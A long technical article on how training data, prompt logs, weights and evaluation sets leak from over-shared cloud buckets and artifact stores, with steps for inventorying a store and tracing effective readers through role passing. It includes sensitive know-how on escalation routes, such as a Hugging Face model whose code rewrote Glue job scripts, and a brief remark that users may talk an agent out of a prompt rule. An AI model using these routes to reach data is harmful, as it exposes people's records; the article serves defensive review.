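# Training data, prompt logs and model weights leaking through over-shared object storage and artifact stores

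## How buckets, artifact stores and their permissions work

Object storage is a cloud service that keeps files of any size under a name and returns them over the network on request. Teams that build AI systems put nearly everything in it, including training data, prompt logs, model weights and evaluation sets. Prompt logs record what users or programs sent to a model and what it answered. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture can run it. Evaluation sets are the questions and answers used to test a model. People, notebooks, scheduled jobs and AI agents can often read all of this through one broad permission. Material then leaks inside the organisation, to colleagues and programs that don't need it, and sometimes outside it, through a lost access key or a setting that makes the storage public.

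### Objects, buckets and prefixes

An object is a stored file together with its name and metadata. An object store can't grant access to anything smaller, so someone who is allowed to read a table of insurance claims stored as one object can read every row. Objects are kept in a bucket, which has its own name. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, calls a bucket a "container" and places it inside a storage account.

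In S3, the object store of Amazon Web Services (AWS), an ordinary bucket is flat and has no folders. Suppose an insurer's data scientists keep last year's claims in a bucket called `claims-ml`, as an object named `datasets/claims/2025.parquet`. The web console shows this object as a file two folders deep. AWS's *Organizing objects in the Amazon S3 console by using folders* explains that the console groups objects whose names begin with the same string and displays that string as a folder. The string is called a prefix, and it can be any leading part of the name, up to the 1,024 bytes that S3 allows for the whole name. The slash is a convention, and according to AWS's *Organizing objects using prefixes*, another character would separate the levels just as well.

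This matters for security because people expect object stores to work like file systems, where files inherit their folder's permissions. Moving an object to `restricted/` doesn't limit access to it until somebody writes a policy that includes that string. Policies match the text of object names, not folders, so a rule for every name that begins with `datasets/claims` also covers `datasets/claims-with-medical-notes/`.

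Listing a bucket and reading an object are also separate permissions. Permission to list exposes only the objects' names, though these can be revealing. A principal with permission to read can fetch any object whose name it already knows, even if it cannot list the bucket.

### One read request, step by step

Suppose code in a notebook requests the claims table. The steps below apply to S3; Google Cloud and Azure have their own policy systems.

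1. The request arrives with a signature made from the credentials of a principal, meaning any identity to which an administrator can grant access: a person, a role, a service account or an application. A request without valid credentials can only be anonymous, since AWS divides all interactions with S3 into authenticated and anonymous ones.
2. S3 gathers the policies that bear on the request. An identity policy belongs to the principal and lists what it may do. A resource policy belongs to the bucket and lists who may do what there. Access control lists, a separate mechanism for buckets and single objects, count too, as AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* sets out.
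3. The system looks through all of these for a statement that forbids the action. One explicit deny ends the matter, whatever the other policies allow.
4. It then checks any limits that the organisation has placed on whole accounts. These grant nothing. They only have to leave the action open.
5. Now the request needs an allow. Where the principal and the bucket belong to the same account, an allow in either the identity policy or the bucket policy will usually do.
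6. Two further limits may apply to the principal: a permissions boundary, which caps what a role can ever do, and a session policy, which caps one period of use.

A request that no policy allows fails at step 5, even if no policy denies it. AWS (2025) makes an exception for the account's root user, who has full access by default.

Step 5 matters to anyone assessing a store because the bucket's own policy is an incomplete list of its readers. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes permissions within one account as the union of what identity policies and the bucket's policy grant. A bucket's policy can be empty while forty roles elsewhere in the account have identity policies that let them read every bucket. For access between accounts, AWS requires an allow from both the account that owns the bucket and the requester's account.

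The permissions boundary in step 6 does not limit every grant. Requests made with a role come from a session of that role, and the session is the principal. If a bucket policy grants access to the role, the boundary still limits that grant. If the policy names the particular session instead, AWS does not block the request just because the boundary fails to allow it, and only an explicit deny will stop it. An explicit deny is the only control here that applies regardless of who wrote the other policies. A bucket owner can use one to block access even to objects that another account owns.

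Encryption can add one more check. Object stores encrypt what they hold, but a store that manages the key itself decrypts the object for every reader who has passed the steps above, so the encryption doesn't restrict access any further. If the team instead uses a key in a separate key service, S3 stores each object with a small data key that is encrypted under the team's key. To answer a read, S3 sends the data key to the key service for decryption, uses the decrypted key to decrypt the object, and then discards that key. AWS requires the reader to have permission to decrypt with the team's key. An allow in the reader's identity policy isn't enough on its own, because the key's own policy must also allow the use.

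The key policy can catch a mistake in the bucket policy. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* describes a setup in which one team manages the bucket and another manages the key. If the first team opens the bucket to the wrong people, they still can't read the data because the second team never gave them permission to decrypt it. This protection depends on the two policies allowing different readers. If every role in the account may use the key, it won't block any of those roles that are given access to the bucket by mistake.

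### A notebook and its execution role

In AI work, the principal is seldom a person. When a data scientist at the insurer runs code in a notebook, an interactive document for writing and running code piece by piece, the code usually reaches the bucket under an execution role. This is the identity under which a notebook or job runs, regardless of who started it. A role has no password and instead supplies temporary credentials to whoever assumes it. AWS's *Understanding domain space permissions and execution roles* describes it as "intended to be assumable by anyone who needs it".

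The same page gives an example from SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service. An administrator gives a team's shared workspace a role with full access to the buckets, and gives each person's private workspace a narrower role that can only read them. A team member can then overwrite the claims table from the shared workspace but only read it from her private one, because the store receives the workspace's role and doesn't consider her name.

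Every program in the notebook also has the role's access, including any package she installs or coding agent she uses. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* explains that when she starts a training job, she names a role in the request, and the job uses that role to fetch its data. If she is allowed to give the job a role with wider access than her notebook has, she can use the job to read data she cannot read directly. It is therefore more useful to count effective readers, meaning everyone and everything that can obtain an object in practice, including by running code as a principal that may read it. Cloud providers' own services also count when they act through service agents, which are identities that the provider creates and manages so that a service can access a customer's resources.

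Shared roles also make it harder to tell who read the data. In SageMaker Studio Classic, an older version of the notebook environment, the access log identifies the reader only by the execution role. That is adequate when each user has a separate role. When several users share one, AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity* says that the log does not distinguish between them without an extra setting. AWS's *Turn on sourceIdentity in CloudTrail logs for SageMaker AI Studio Classic* documents this setting, which adds the user's profile name to the log entries but does not change the role's permissions.

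In August 2025, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now supports trusted identity propagation* (2025) announced one exception, a way to carry the person's identity along with the role's. An administrator can then grant a named user or group access to one prefix, and the log shows on whose behalf the role acted. This works only where users log in through AWS's central sign-on service, and AWS's *Setting up trusted identity propagation with SageMaker Studio* warns that an existing SageMaker domain, which groups users and their workspaces, cannot change its login method. Without such an arrangement, it is safer to assume that everyone who can use a role has all of its permissions.

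### What an artifact store adds

Data scientists usually work through an artifact store rather than directly with buckets. An artifact store is a service that keeps the outputs of jobs, such as models, logs and packages, usually in an underlying bucket. The most common kind in AI work is an experiment tracker, which records the settings and results of each training run. A model registry keeps named versions of finished models. Package repositories hold software libraries, and container repositories hold programs bundled with everything they need to run. These containers are unrelated to Azure's storage containers.

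MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker, splits its storage in the usual way. Large files such as model weights, images and tables go to the bucket, while settings, scores and labels go to a database, according to MLflow's *Artifact Stores*. A model that appears as one item in the tracker is therefore both a database record and an object in the bucket, each with its own access rules. Which rules apply depends on the route the file takes.

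The artifact store can fetch the file under its own identity and pass it on, so users need no permission on the bucket. The bucket's policies then apply only to the server, and the artifact store decides who gets what. According to MLflow, this service gives its users access to all artifacts that the server can reach. A bucket policy that names only the server may therefore give six hundred people access.

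Alternatively, the artifact store can give the client a location in the bucket, which the client accesses with its own credentials. The bucket's policies then apply to each client, but a client can also use those credentials to bypass the artifact store and any rule that exists only in the tracker. MLflow's documentation says this "might not be a good practice for access and security governance", though it spares the server the traffic. That judgment is a little too general. Direct access is certainly worse than going through the server if everyone shares one wide role. But if each team has a narrow role, the bucket's policies can separate the teams and its log can show which team read what. If the server fetches the objects instead, it is the only client that appears to the policies and in the log.

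Some services combine the two by issuing a signed link, a web address that carries its own permission, so anyone who has the link can use it.

Other systems offer the same choice under different names. GitLab, a platform for hosting and building code, can either pass all downloads through its server or let clients download from the bucket. GitLab's *Object storage* lists packages, job outputs and archived job logs among the files concerned. Container registries have offered the choice too. An old code note in the storage project FrostFS's copy of the Distribution registry describes redirects that send clients directly to the storage behind it. Azure Machine Learning lets a team connect storage with either a stored credential, which everyone using the connection shares, or the identity of the user or the machine.

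One installation can use both routes at once. When an MLflow administrator switches from direct access to fetching by the server, existing experiments keep their old storage location, and their users still need credentials for the bucket. Anyone who checks only the current setting will be wrong about how users reach the files from those older experiments.

### What one training run writes

Back at the insurer, the data scientist starts run 0412, which trains a language model to answer questions about claims. The role that reads the claims table also writes, and by the next morning the bucket holds a good deal more than a model:

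- `runs/0412/data/` has a cleaned copy of the claims table. Any rule that protects the prefix `datasets/claims/` does not cover it.
- `runs/0412/code/` has a snapshot of the job's code, with whatever passwords or comments its author left there.
- `runs/0412/logs/` has the text that the job printed, which may include sample rows and error messages that quote them.
- `runs/0412/checkpoints/` has the saved states of the model during training, often with the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A long run can leave dozens, and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model.
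- `runs/0412/model/` has the final weights.
- `runs/0412/eval/` has the scores, frequently with each test question, the correct answer and the model's answer side by side. Such a file is a second copy of the evaluation set.

According to Microsoft, Azure Machine Learning stores uploaded data, code snapshots, cached pipeline data, metrics and models. Microsoft's *az ml datastore* also lists job logs and outputs. Prompt logs accumulate once people use the model. MLflow can record the inputs and outputs of each step in an application as a trace and move older traces from its database into a bucket, where customers' questions may be stored alongside the checkpoints.

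These objects don't inherit labels or restrictions from their source data unless somebody arranges it. After a year of such runs, the bucket can become a shadow data lake, a large store of mixed data with no owner, catalogue, retention rule or access review. Deleting a run in the tracker may not delete its files. MLflow, for example, keeps them so that users can restore the run, and permanently deletes them only when someone runs a separate clean-up.

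### Three kinds of exposure

A leak from such a store can come about in three ways, and they differ in what happens at the moment of the read.

The most common problem is probably that a store is over-shared internally, meaning that many more effective readers can obtain its objects than the work requires. The request for the claims table comes from a valid role, a policy allows it, and every check works as designed. The fault is that the permission is too broad, and the log may show nothing unusual.

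Access can also leave the organisation through a shared key or link. An engineer might paste an access key into a notebook and share the notebook, or send a signed link to a supplier who forwards it. The store answers requests with a valid signature and cannot detect that the sender is a stranger, who gets whatever access the key or link allows. For a broad role, that may be the whole bucket.

A public store has a policy that allows anonymous requests, so anyone who finds or guesses an object's address can read it without a credential.

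Encrypting objects with a separate key protects against some kinds of exposure better than others. AWS requires a valid signature on requests for objects encrypted this way, so a public bucket policy alone does not expose them to anonymous readers. The key gives no protection against a stolen credential if the role behind it is allowed to decrypt. Within the organisation, the key blocks only people who have access to the bucket but not permission to use the key.

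## Taking inventory of a shared store

Who should be able to read an object depends on what the object is, and perhaps nobody knows what is in a bucket that several teams have used for years. A review of the bucket therefore starts with an inventory of what it holds, where each part came from and who is responsible for it.

### How a project bucket becomes a shadow data lake

The insurer's `claims-ml` bucket began three years ago with one table and four data scientists. Its policy let all four read everything, which was reasonable for a bucket that small.

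Software writes most of the files in a shared store. A machine-learning service needs somewhere to save its output before anyone has chosen a place, so it comes with a default location, which few people change. For example, when a team creates a workspace in Azure Machine Learning, the shared area where it trains and tracks models, Azure also creates a storage account with a container inside it. The workspace's default datastore, or saved storage connection, is called `workspaceblobstore` and points to this container. Microsoft says that workspace artifacts, job logs and job outputs all go there. It also lists three more datastores in the same account: a container for metrics and models, and two file shares for notebook data and further uploads. An inventory of a workspace should therefore cover the whole account. Microsoft's *Identify Azure Machine Learning resources* advises care over who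 gets full access to a workspace, because anyone who has it can find all of the team's outputs there.

People then add copies to save time. Palo Alto Networks' *Shadow Data Is Inevitable, But Security Risks Aren’t* gives the example of marketing analysts who move customer data into one analytics service while a support team keeps the same data in another. At the insurer, a data scientist waited nine days for an export from the claims database, then put it in the bucket to avoid waiting again.

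Nothing in the bucket expires, so an object stays until somebody is sure that nobody needs it and deletes it. *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (Gahi, 2026) describes stores that end up too expensive to maintain and too risky to delete. Gahi has spent fifteen years building and rescuing data lakes, mostly for financial and telecommunications companies in Morocco and West Africa. Even a deliberate clean-up can leave the data behind. Microsoft notes that deleting a datastore in Azure Machine Learning removes only the connection. The files stay in storage, where the team may no longer think to look.

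Names also lose their meaning over time. A prefix such as `runs/0412/` is useful only to someone who can look up run 0412 in the tracker. A name such as `old/final2/` was probably clear only briefly, and the person who could explain it may have left. Gahi estimates that documentation that takes hours when data arrives may take weeks to reconstruct years later, if anyone can recover the information at all.

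New teams keep asking for access. The administrator gives each one the same bucket-wide grant as the last, because it is known to work and a narrower grant would require a list of the prefixes the team needs, which nobody has. The policy was written for four people and now covers 310, along with all their jobs and notebooks.

### Why a copy loses the database's restrictions

A database can restrict access much more finely than an object store. The insurer's claims database shows a claims handler only the rows for her region and hides the medical notes from her. The database software applies these rules each time it answers a query. An export job runs one query, usually under an identity that can see everything, and writes the result to a file. The rules aren't copied to the object store, which couldn't apply them to single rows anyway.

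An exported copy of a database often escapes the original's ownership and retention controls, according to NHIMG's *Shadow Database*. For example, if an insurer deletes a former customer from its database, her claims are still in last year's export.

Some data-lake services can restore row and column rules, but mainly for tables. *Membrane* (2025), a proposal for controlling access to data lakes through cryptography, explains that programs have difficulty enforcing rules on unstructured data because it has no consistent format. Its method requires the data owner to convert such data into structured form first. The insurer could therefore restore the rules for its exported claims table if readers go through the service and can't fetch the underlying object directly, but it has no similar option for a folder of chat transcripts or notebooks.

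### Where the terms come from

Gahi traces "data lake" to a 2010 blog post by James Dixon, then chief technology officer of the software company Pentaho. "Shadow data" comes from a vendor, the cloud security company Elastica, which was using the term by 2014 for oversharing in file services that employers had approved. Elastica's research found regulated data in 20% of "broadly shared" files, according to Dark Reading's *20% Of 'Broadly Shared' Data Contains Regulated Info*, but Vijayan (2014) gave 20% as the share of all 100 million files that Elastica had analysed. Blue Coat, which bought Elastica in 2015, later credited Elastica's researchers with first identifying shadow data, in an announcement that also promotes the Elastica product. Asia Pacific Security Magazine published the announcement as *Enterprise shadow data threat on rise as cloud app usage surges*.

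Sellers have since stretched the term "shadow data". BigID's *What Is Shadow Data?* applies it to training datasets and experimental copies that AI developers make outside the usual controls. Symmetry Systems, a competitor, objected that the term lumps together problems with different remedies. Its article *Say Goodbye to Shadow Data & Hello to Descriptive Terms* (Security Boulevard, 2023) proposed plainer labels, including redundant, obsolete, dormant, trivial and misplaced data. These work better in an inventory because each suggests an action.

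The origin of the term "shadow data lake" is unclear. The term is useful, but Elastica's percentages are weak evidence about AI buckets because they come from documents in services such as Google Drive and Box.

### The inventory, step by step

1. Export the object list. In S3, a live inventory table covers all existing objects and updates hourly, according to AWS, whereas the journal table that accompanies it covers only new objects and changes. Azure produces a daily or weekly report. At the example price in Microsoft's *Azure Storage blob inventory*, $0.003 per million objects, a list of three million costs about a cent. The rule for the report must ask for old versions, snapshots and recoverable deleted objects, or the report will omit them. Azure also doesn't track when someone last read an object unless an administrator turns this on, so it is worth doing that a few months ahead. Google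 Cloud offers reports for single buckets, but Google Cloud's *Inventory reports* warns that collating many of them by hand can be difficult. Its organisation-wide alternative, Storage Insights datasets, requires a subscription, according to Google Cloud.

2. Group the objects by prefix and file type, and add up the count and size of each group. Content hashes help to find duplicates. In S3, the hash known as an ETag depends partly on how someone uploaded and encrypted the object, as AWS's *S3 Metadata journal tables schema* explains, so two identical files can have different ETags.

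3. Open a sample from each group, including the oldest and largest objects and several random ones. Be careful with pickles, files in which Python saves objects from a running program. Loading a pickle can run code hidden in it, so use an isolated machine that has no credentials for the bucket.

4. Find the job that wrote each group. The S3 journal is less help here than it first appears. AWS records the requester's account number or the AWS service, plus an IP address for user requests, but not the role or the job. A run number in the prefix often leads to the right entry in the experiment tracker. In Azure, the inventory can include the source from which someone copied an object.

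5. Name an owner who has the authority to delete the group. The person who created it may be the wrong choice, particularly if she has changed teams. When nobody comes forward, the manager who pays for the bucket should own the group until someone else does.

6. Label each group by kind (training data, prompt log, weights, evaluation set, job log) and by sensitivity. The most sensitive object in the sample sets the level for the group, and a group that nobody can identify counts as highly sensitive. Object tags are a good place for the labels because access rules can use them later.

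7. Mark what can go. Check first for legal retention duties and for released models that depend on the files. Then remove access, wait a month for complaints, and delete. In a bucket that keeps versions, an ordinary deletion may only add a marker on top of the old version, which remains readable to anyone with permission to fetch versions.

### What automatic classifiers skip

Cloud providers sell scanners that look for personal data and other sensitive content in a bucket. These scanners greatly reduce the sampling needed for ordinary business files, but many of the largest files in AI work are in formats they don't open.

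Amazon Macie, the AWS scanner, scans files in the formats listed in AWS's *Supported storage classes and formats*. Google's discovery service, which profiles stored data across an organisation, sorts files into groups and doesn't scan the "AI Models" group, according to Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes*. The service also doesn't scan file types missing from its list.

| File | Google discovery scan | Amazon Macie |
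|---|---|---|
| Parquet table (`.parquet`) | Not listed, so not scanned | Scanned |
| Dataset shard, one piece of a split dataset, as `.tar.gz` | Scanned | Scanned |
| The same shard as `.zst` | Not listed, so not scanned | Skipped |
| Pickle (`.pkl`) | Not scanned | Skipped |
| Weights (`.safetensors`, `.pt`, `.ckpt`) | Not scanned | Skipped |
| Notebook with its outputs (`.ipynb`) | Not listed, so not scanned | Unclear: the list of text formats ends with "and others" |

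Some gaps in scanning are easy to overlook. Google's discovery service ignores files that have no extension or that end in `.1` or `.2`, as older log files often do. It also groups `.prompt` files under AI Models, so it won't scan prompt logs saved with that extension. Macie reads only the latest version of an object, so it can miss customer names that someone removed but that remain in an earlier version.

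Google also offers inspection jobs, which a team can run on a particular location. By default, these jobs convert unrecognised files to text and scan the result, although Google Cloud warns that this affects detection quality. The scan may work for notebooks, which are stored as text, but will probably find little in Parquet files, which are normally compressed.

A clean scan therefore means little until the team knows how much of the data the scanner opened. AWS reports the number and total size of skipped objects for each bucket, and the team should list these figures with the findings. For databases, AWS suggests exporting a snapshot to S3 so that Macie can scan it. This creates another unrestricted copy, so the team should give it a separate bucket and a deletion date before the export starts.

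A list of the formats a classifier supports doesn't indicate how much sensitive data it detects in the files it opens. A simple test is to put the same fifty fake customer records in one file of each format and count how many the scan reports from each file. Even a scanner that finds all fifty may miss an evaluation set, because the questions contain no card numbers or names and look like any other text.

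### A 40 TB bucket

Suppose the insurer follows this procedure for `claims-ml`, which now holds 3.1 million objects. The figures are invented, and the asterisk stands for any run number.

| Group | Objects | TB | Owner | Kind | Sensitivity | Action |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|
| `datasets/claims/` (Parquet) | 4,200 | 3.1 | Claims data team | Training data | High: medical notes | Keep as the reference copy |
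| `runs/*/data/` (Parquet) | 61,000 | 9.4 | Model team | Copies of training data | High | Delete 7.9 TB that jobs can recreate |
| `runs/*/checkpoints/` | 18,500 | 17.2 | Model team | Weights | High: trained on claims | Keep the last for each released model; delete 14.6 TB |
| `runs/*/model/` | 2,900 | 1.3 | Model team | Weights | High | Keep released versions; review the rest |
| `runs/*/logs/` and `code/` | 1,240,000 | 0.6 | Platform team | Job logs and code | High: errors quote claims | Expire after 90 days |
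| `runs/*/eval/` (JSON) | 7,400 | 0.1 | Evaluation team | Evaluation set copies | High: contains answers | Move to a separate bucket |
| `traces/` (JSON) | 1,650,000 | 2.2 | Claims assistant team | Prompt logs | High: customers' questions | Set a retention period |
| `tmp-export/` (`.sql.zst`) | 300 | 3.8 | None found; head of data science for now | Database exports | High until someone proves otherwise | Remove access; delete after 30 days |
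| `old/` (pickles) | 115,700 | 2.3 | Left the company; head of data science for now | Unknown | High until someone proves otherwise | Remove access; inspect in isolation |
| Total | 3,100,000 | 40.0 | | | | Delete 26.3 TB |

The size of a group of files is a poor guide to how much a leak would matter. Job logs, code and prompt logs make up 93% of the objects but only 7% of the storage, so a team that sorts by size to cut its storage bill will be late to review the customers' questions in the prompt logs. The evaluation files are the smallest group, and a single leak could make them worthless.

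Macie would skip the weights, the pickles and the `.zst` exports in this bucket, which total 24.6 TB. If the same files were on Google Cloud, its discovery service would also skip the Parquet tables, bringing the total to 37.1 TB. The 300 files in `tmp-export/` are perhaps the worst find, since each may contain an entire database and neither scanner would open them.

Gahi offers a way to judge how far a store has decayed. A lake counts as a "data swamp" if it meets three of six conditions:

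- more than half of its datasets have no owner;
- less than 40% of the required descriptions exist;
- more than 40% of its datasets have gone unused for 90 days;
- nobody can trace the origin of data in critical pipelines;
- more than 20% of its datasets are duplicates;
- nothing checks data automatically on arrival.

Before the inventory, five of the insurer's nine groups had no owner, four had gone unread for 90 days, and nothing checked incoming files. That is enough for the lake to fail Gahi's test, though counting thousands of separate datasets instead of nine groups could change the result. Gahi describes the limits as unvalidated rules of thumb. The "stricter" limit Gahi recommends for banks and hospitals, 30% for descriptions instead of 40%, appears to be backwards because it would let more lakes pass. The suggestion to watch how the figures change from quarter to quarter is more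 useful. None of the six conditions measures access, so a well-organized lake with an owner for every dataset could pass even if everyone in the company can read it.

### The case for sharing

Teams that can't get what they need from a central store tend to build their own, so the risks of sharing don't by themselves justify giving every team a private bucket. Safari Books Online's *Starting a Data Lake* describes business groups that got tired of waiting for central IT and set up small clusters, or "data puddles", outside its control. Limited access to data is a cause of shadow data, according to DZone's *Where the Data Silos Are*, because it forces people to work around the official systems, as the insurer's nine-day wait did.

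Separate stores also make some work impossible. Atlassian, which makes Jira, kept each product's data in separate databases and had no consolidated view for analysis, so it built a central data lake. A shared store lets one AI research team reuse another's cleaned dataset or continue from its checkpoint without paying to produce either again. *Securing Big Data systems, A cybersecurity management discussion* (2019) argues more generally that a lake gives different tools a single view of a company's data, but acknowledges that such a large store needs effective access control.

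Gahi is sceptical about the benefits. Teams often withhold data for political reasons, and a common bucket doesn't change their incentives. It doesn't prevent duplicates either, since the insurer's 9.4 TB of copies in `runs/*/data/` are in the same bucket as the original. Much of the evidence on both sides is experience and argument. Atlassian's account concerns one company, and Gahi declines to calculate failure rates from confidential projects.

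Using references to data reduces copying more than sharing a bucket does. Microsoft says a data asset in Azure Machine Learning stores the data's location and a copy of its metadata, while the data stays where it is. Databricks, which sells a data platform built around this idea, likewise recommends bringing applications to the data. If the insurer's training jobs recorded which version of the claims table they used, most wouldn't need to save another copy.

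The argument for sharing supports keeping one well-described copy that everyone can find, but it doesn't require everyone to be able to read that copy. The insurer could list the claims table in a catalogue open to all 310 people and grant access only to those who need the data. Approval would have to come within hours, because after another nine-day wait the next data scientist would make her own copy too.

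## Finding out who can read each object

After the inventory, the insurer knows what `claims-ml` holds and who is responsible for each part. Finding out who can read each part is harder, because access policies mostly name roles, and they don't show whether one person or several hundred hold a role.

### What counts as an effective reader

To find an object's effective readers, start with the principals whose read requests the store would grant. Add every person and program that can act as one of them. Then look for anyone who can act as the people and programs just added, and keep going until a round adds nobody. With *R* for the set of readers:

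- *R*₀ contains every principal that may read the object.
- *R*ₙ₊₁ contains everything in *R*ₙ, plus everyone and everything that can act as a member of *R*ₙ.

An organisation has a limited number of people and programs, so the set stops growing, usually after a few rounds. Its final members are the effective readers.

Here, someone can act as a principal if they can cause a read under that principal's identity and get the data it returns. A clerk who can only start a fixed monthly report on the claims table can cause the read, but she can't get the data if the report contains only totals. If she can also edit the report's code, she can do both, because she can have it copy the table to somewhere she can read.

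Later rounds find readers nobody intended. Suppose a nightly job reads the claims table under a role and loads its script from a bucket called `shared-scripts`. The first round adds the job to the set of readers. The second adds everyone who can write to `shared-scripts`, because they can change what the job does. If a deployment tool copies scripts there from a code repository, the third adds everyone who can approve changes to that repository. Write access to `shared-scripts` therefore gives read access to the claims table, although no single policy connects the two.

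### The search, step by step

The names below are AWS's, but the same steps work in Google Cloud and Azure.

1. Choose one object from each group in the inventory. Take a second one if the policies treat some names in the group differently.

2. List the principals that may read it, using the bucket's policy, the identity policies in the account and any grants to other accounts. Then strike out those that an explicit deny, a permissions boundary or the encryption key's policy would stop. AWS's troubleshooting advice for SageMaker is misleading on this point. It tells readers that if a bucket has a policy, the policy must allow the execution role, which is normally unnecessary within one account. The example that AWS gives is really of an explicit deny, and anyone who takes the advice literally will miss every reader who comes in through an identity policy.

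3. Find everything that runs under each principal. In SageMaker an administrator can attach one role to a whole domain, to a person's profile or to a shared space, and AWS documents a separate console tab for each. Add scheduled jobs, deployed models and agents.

4. Find out who controls each of these. For a notebook, that means everyone who can open it. For a job, it means everyone who can edit its settings, its code or the script it loads. For an agent, it means everyone who can give it instructions and receive its output.

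5. Find out who can hand the role to something new. AWS calls this passing a role, and its documentation lists 17 kinds of SageMaker request that do it, from creating a notebook to starting a labelling job.

6. Look for stored credentials that belong to any of these principals, such as keys in a saved storage connection, a secrets service or a container image. Whoever can read the credential can act as the principal.

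7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each new principal until there are none left.

8. Count each person once, but keep a note of every route that person has. List separately the administrators who can't read the object now but could change a policy to let themselves in.

Step 5 often produces the largest jump. When an administrator creates an execution role in the AWS console, AWS automatically attaches a policy called `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`. According to AWS, this policy allows its holder to pass all of the account's roles to SageMaker. SageMaker can only use a role whose trust policy allows it to, but every SageMaker execution role needs such a trust policy to work. A data scientist whose notebook has `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess` can therefore start a job under another team's execution role. Unless something else forbids it, she is an effective reader of everything that any execution role in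 the account can read. Giving each team its own narrow role may not stop teams from reading each other's data.

### One role, 120 people

The insurer keeps scanned medical reports in a second bucket, `claims-medical`, which its staff consider the best-protected store in the company. The bucket's policy allows one role, `medical-training`, to read the reports and explicitly denies read access to every other principal. No identity policy in the account can add a reader, so *R*₀ has one member. The administrators here have removed the SageMaker-wide permission to pass roles, but 41 people have specific permission to pass `medical-training`. The figures are invented.

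| Route to `medical-training` | People who have it | People not counted in a row above |
|---|---:|---:|
| A private notebook that runs under the role | 9 | 9 |
| A shared workspace that runs under it | 34 | 27 |
| Permission to start a job with it | 41 | 22 |
| Permission to edit one of 30 scheduled jobs, or a script that one of them loads | 38 | 17 |
| Access to a claims agent that runs under it | 85 | 45 |
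| Total | | 120 |

The policy names one role, which 120 people, 30 scheduled jobs and one agent can use. The bucket's owner probably meant to give access to the nine people in the first row.

The middle column adds up to 207 because many people have more than one route, so the insurer can't assume that closing a route will remove everyone who has it. Taking the role away from the shared workspace would remove at most 27 people, and fewer if some of them can also start jobs. The 45 people in the last row have no other route, so taking the role away from the agent would cut the count from 120 to 75.

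Whether those 45 belong in the count depends on how the agent is built. If its search tool can fetch any report in the bucket, everyone who can ask it questions is an effective reader of every report. An instruction in the agent's prompt to keep medical details private doesn't change this, because it has no effect on what the store returns and a user may talk the agent out of it. If the tool's code instead checks each user's login and fetches only reports for claims that user handles, each user is an effective reader of only those reports.

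The 30 jobs are worth checking separately because each one writes something. If one copies the text of the medical reports to `runs/` in `claims-ml`, 310 people can read the copy, while only 120 can read the original.

### AWS: default roles that reach every bucket

The insurer's own administrators made the role too easy to use, but in other cases the platform supplied roles that were too broad from the start. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reported in 2025 on the roles that AWS services create or recommend when a customer first uses them. SageMaker's quick setup created an execution role that could read and write objects in every bucket in the account, and notebooks ran under this role by default. The default roles for Glue, AWS's data-preparation service, and for the notebooks of EMR, its big-data service, came with `AmazonS3FullAccess`, which grants full access to all buckets. Ray, an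 open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work over many machines, had the same policy hardcoded for the role it creates on AWS.

Write access turned out to be at least as serious as read access. Several AWS services keep their scripts and templates in buckets, so code that can write to every bucket can change what those services do. Aqua demonstrated this with a model published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. SageMaker ran the code that came with the model under the default role, and that code altered the scripts of Glue jobs. Hugging Face's library has a setting for refusing such code, but it didn't help because SageMaker loaded the file another way. The model's publisher could then read whatever the Glue jobs could read, so a list of effective readers has to include that publisher.

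AWS told Aqua that the services were "operating as expected" but changed them. It narrowed the SageMaker and EMR defaults to the buckets that belong to the setup, restricted the permissions that Glue grants when it creates a role, and emailed affected customers telling them to act. Ray's security team had not replied when Aqua published, so anyone who runs Ray on AWS should check what the role `ray-autoscaler-v1` allows.

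The emails were necessary because, as SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* points out, a role created before the change keeps the wide permissions until somebody edits it. In SentinelOne's 2025 test, a notebook under the older default role could download files from another SageMaker domain's bucket. It could also download Terraform state files from a production bucket. Terraform sets up cloud resources from written definitions, and its state files often contain passwords. The creation date of a default role is therefore worth checking first.

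SentinelOne also found that the default role could obtain stored credentials, and the change to the S3 policy did not prevent this. The role could read any secret in AWS Secrets Manager whose name began with `AmazonSageMaker-` or that carried a particular SageMaker tag, even if another domain had created it. It could also download container images from every repository in the account, and one of the test images contained a database password.

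`AmazonSageMakerFullAccess` is narrower than the old default. It allows access only to objects that have certain words in their name or their bucket's name, mainly "sagemaker" and "aws-glue". The role can still list every bucket, and so learn the names of all the objects. Every team with this policy shares the default bucket used by SageMaker's programming tools, because its name has the form `sagemaker-{region}-{account}`. A file's name can also make it readable by accident. If someone at the insurer saves a database export in `claims-ml` as `tmp-export/sagemaker-test.sql.zst`, every role with this policy can fetch it, even though the same roles can't fetch the export next to it.

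### The June 2026 policy for job roles

On 4 June 2026, AWS published another ready-made policy, `AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess`, for the roles that run training, processing and similar jobs. It allows a job to read objects, write objects and list buckets. The resource in that statement is an asterisk, meaning any bucket, and AWS then adds a condition:

```
"StringEquals": { "s3:ResourceAccount": "${aws:PrincipalAccount}" }
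```

The left side is the ID of the account that owns the bucket. When a request is made, AWS fills in the right side with the ID of the role's account. The statement applies only if the two match, so it gives the job access to every bucket in its own account but none in other accounts.

How much the condition helps depends on how the company divides its accounts. If each team has its own account, a job can't go beyond its team's buckets, but the condition doesn't separate claims, payroll and research if they share one. It still gives some protection against data leaving the company, because code in the job can't use this grant to write to a stranger's bucket. But the condition isn't a deny, so another policy on the same role could still allow such a write.

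The policy also allows decryption with any key in the account, provided that the request comes through S3, so a request can pass the encryption check as well as the S3 check. The key's own policy must still permit the use, but a common form of key policy leaves that decision to identity policies, and for such a key this grant is enough. The explicit deny on `claims-medical` would still protect that bucket.

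The same policy lets a job call any AI agent or Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on request) in the account. Each agent and function has its own role, so a thorough search has to follow them too. For example, if a function reads the payroll bucket and returns rows to its caller, every job with this policy can read payroll data.

None of this happens until an administrator attaches the policy to a role. AWS still generally advises choosing the most restricted policy that does the job, but after removing account-wide access from one default in 2025, it offered that access again as an option in 2026. This is understandable, because AWS can't know which buckets a customer's jobs will need, and a job fails at once if it can't access its data but runs normally if it has too much access. Aqua gives much the same explanation for the open-source projects that grant broad roles.

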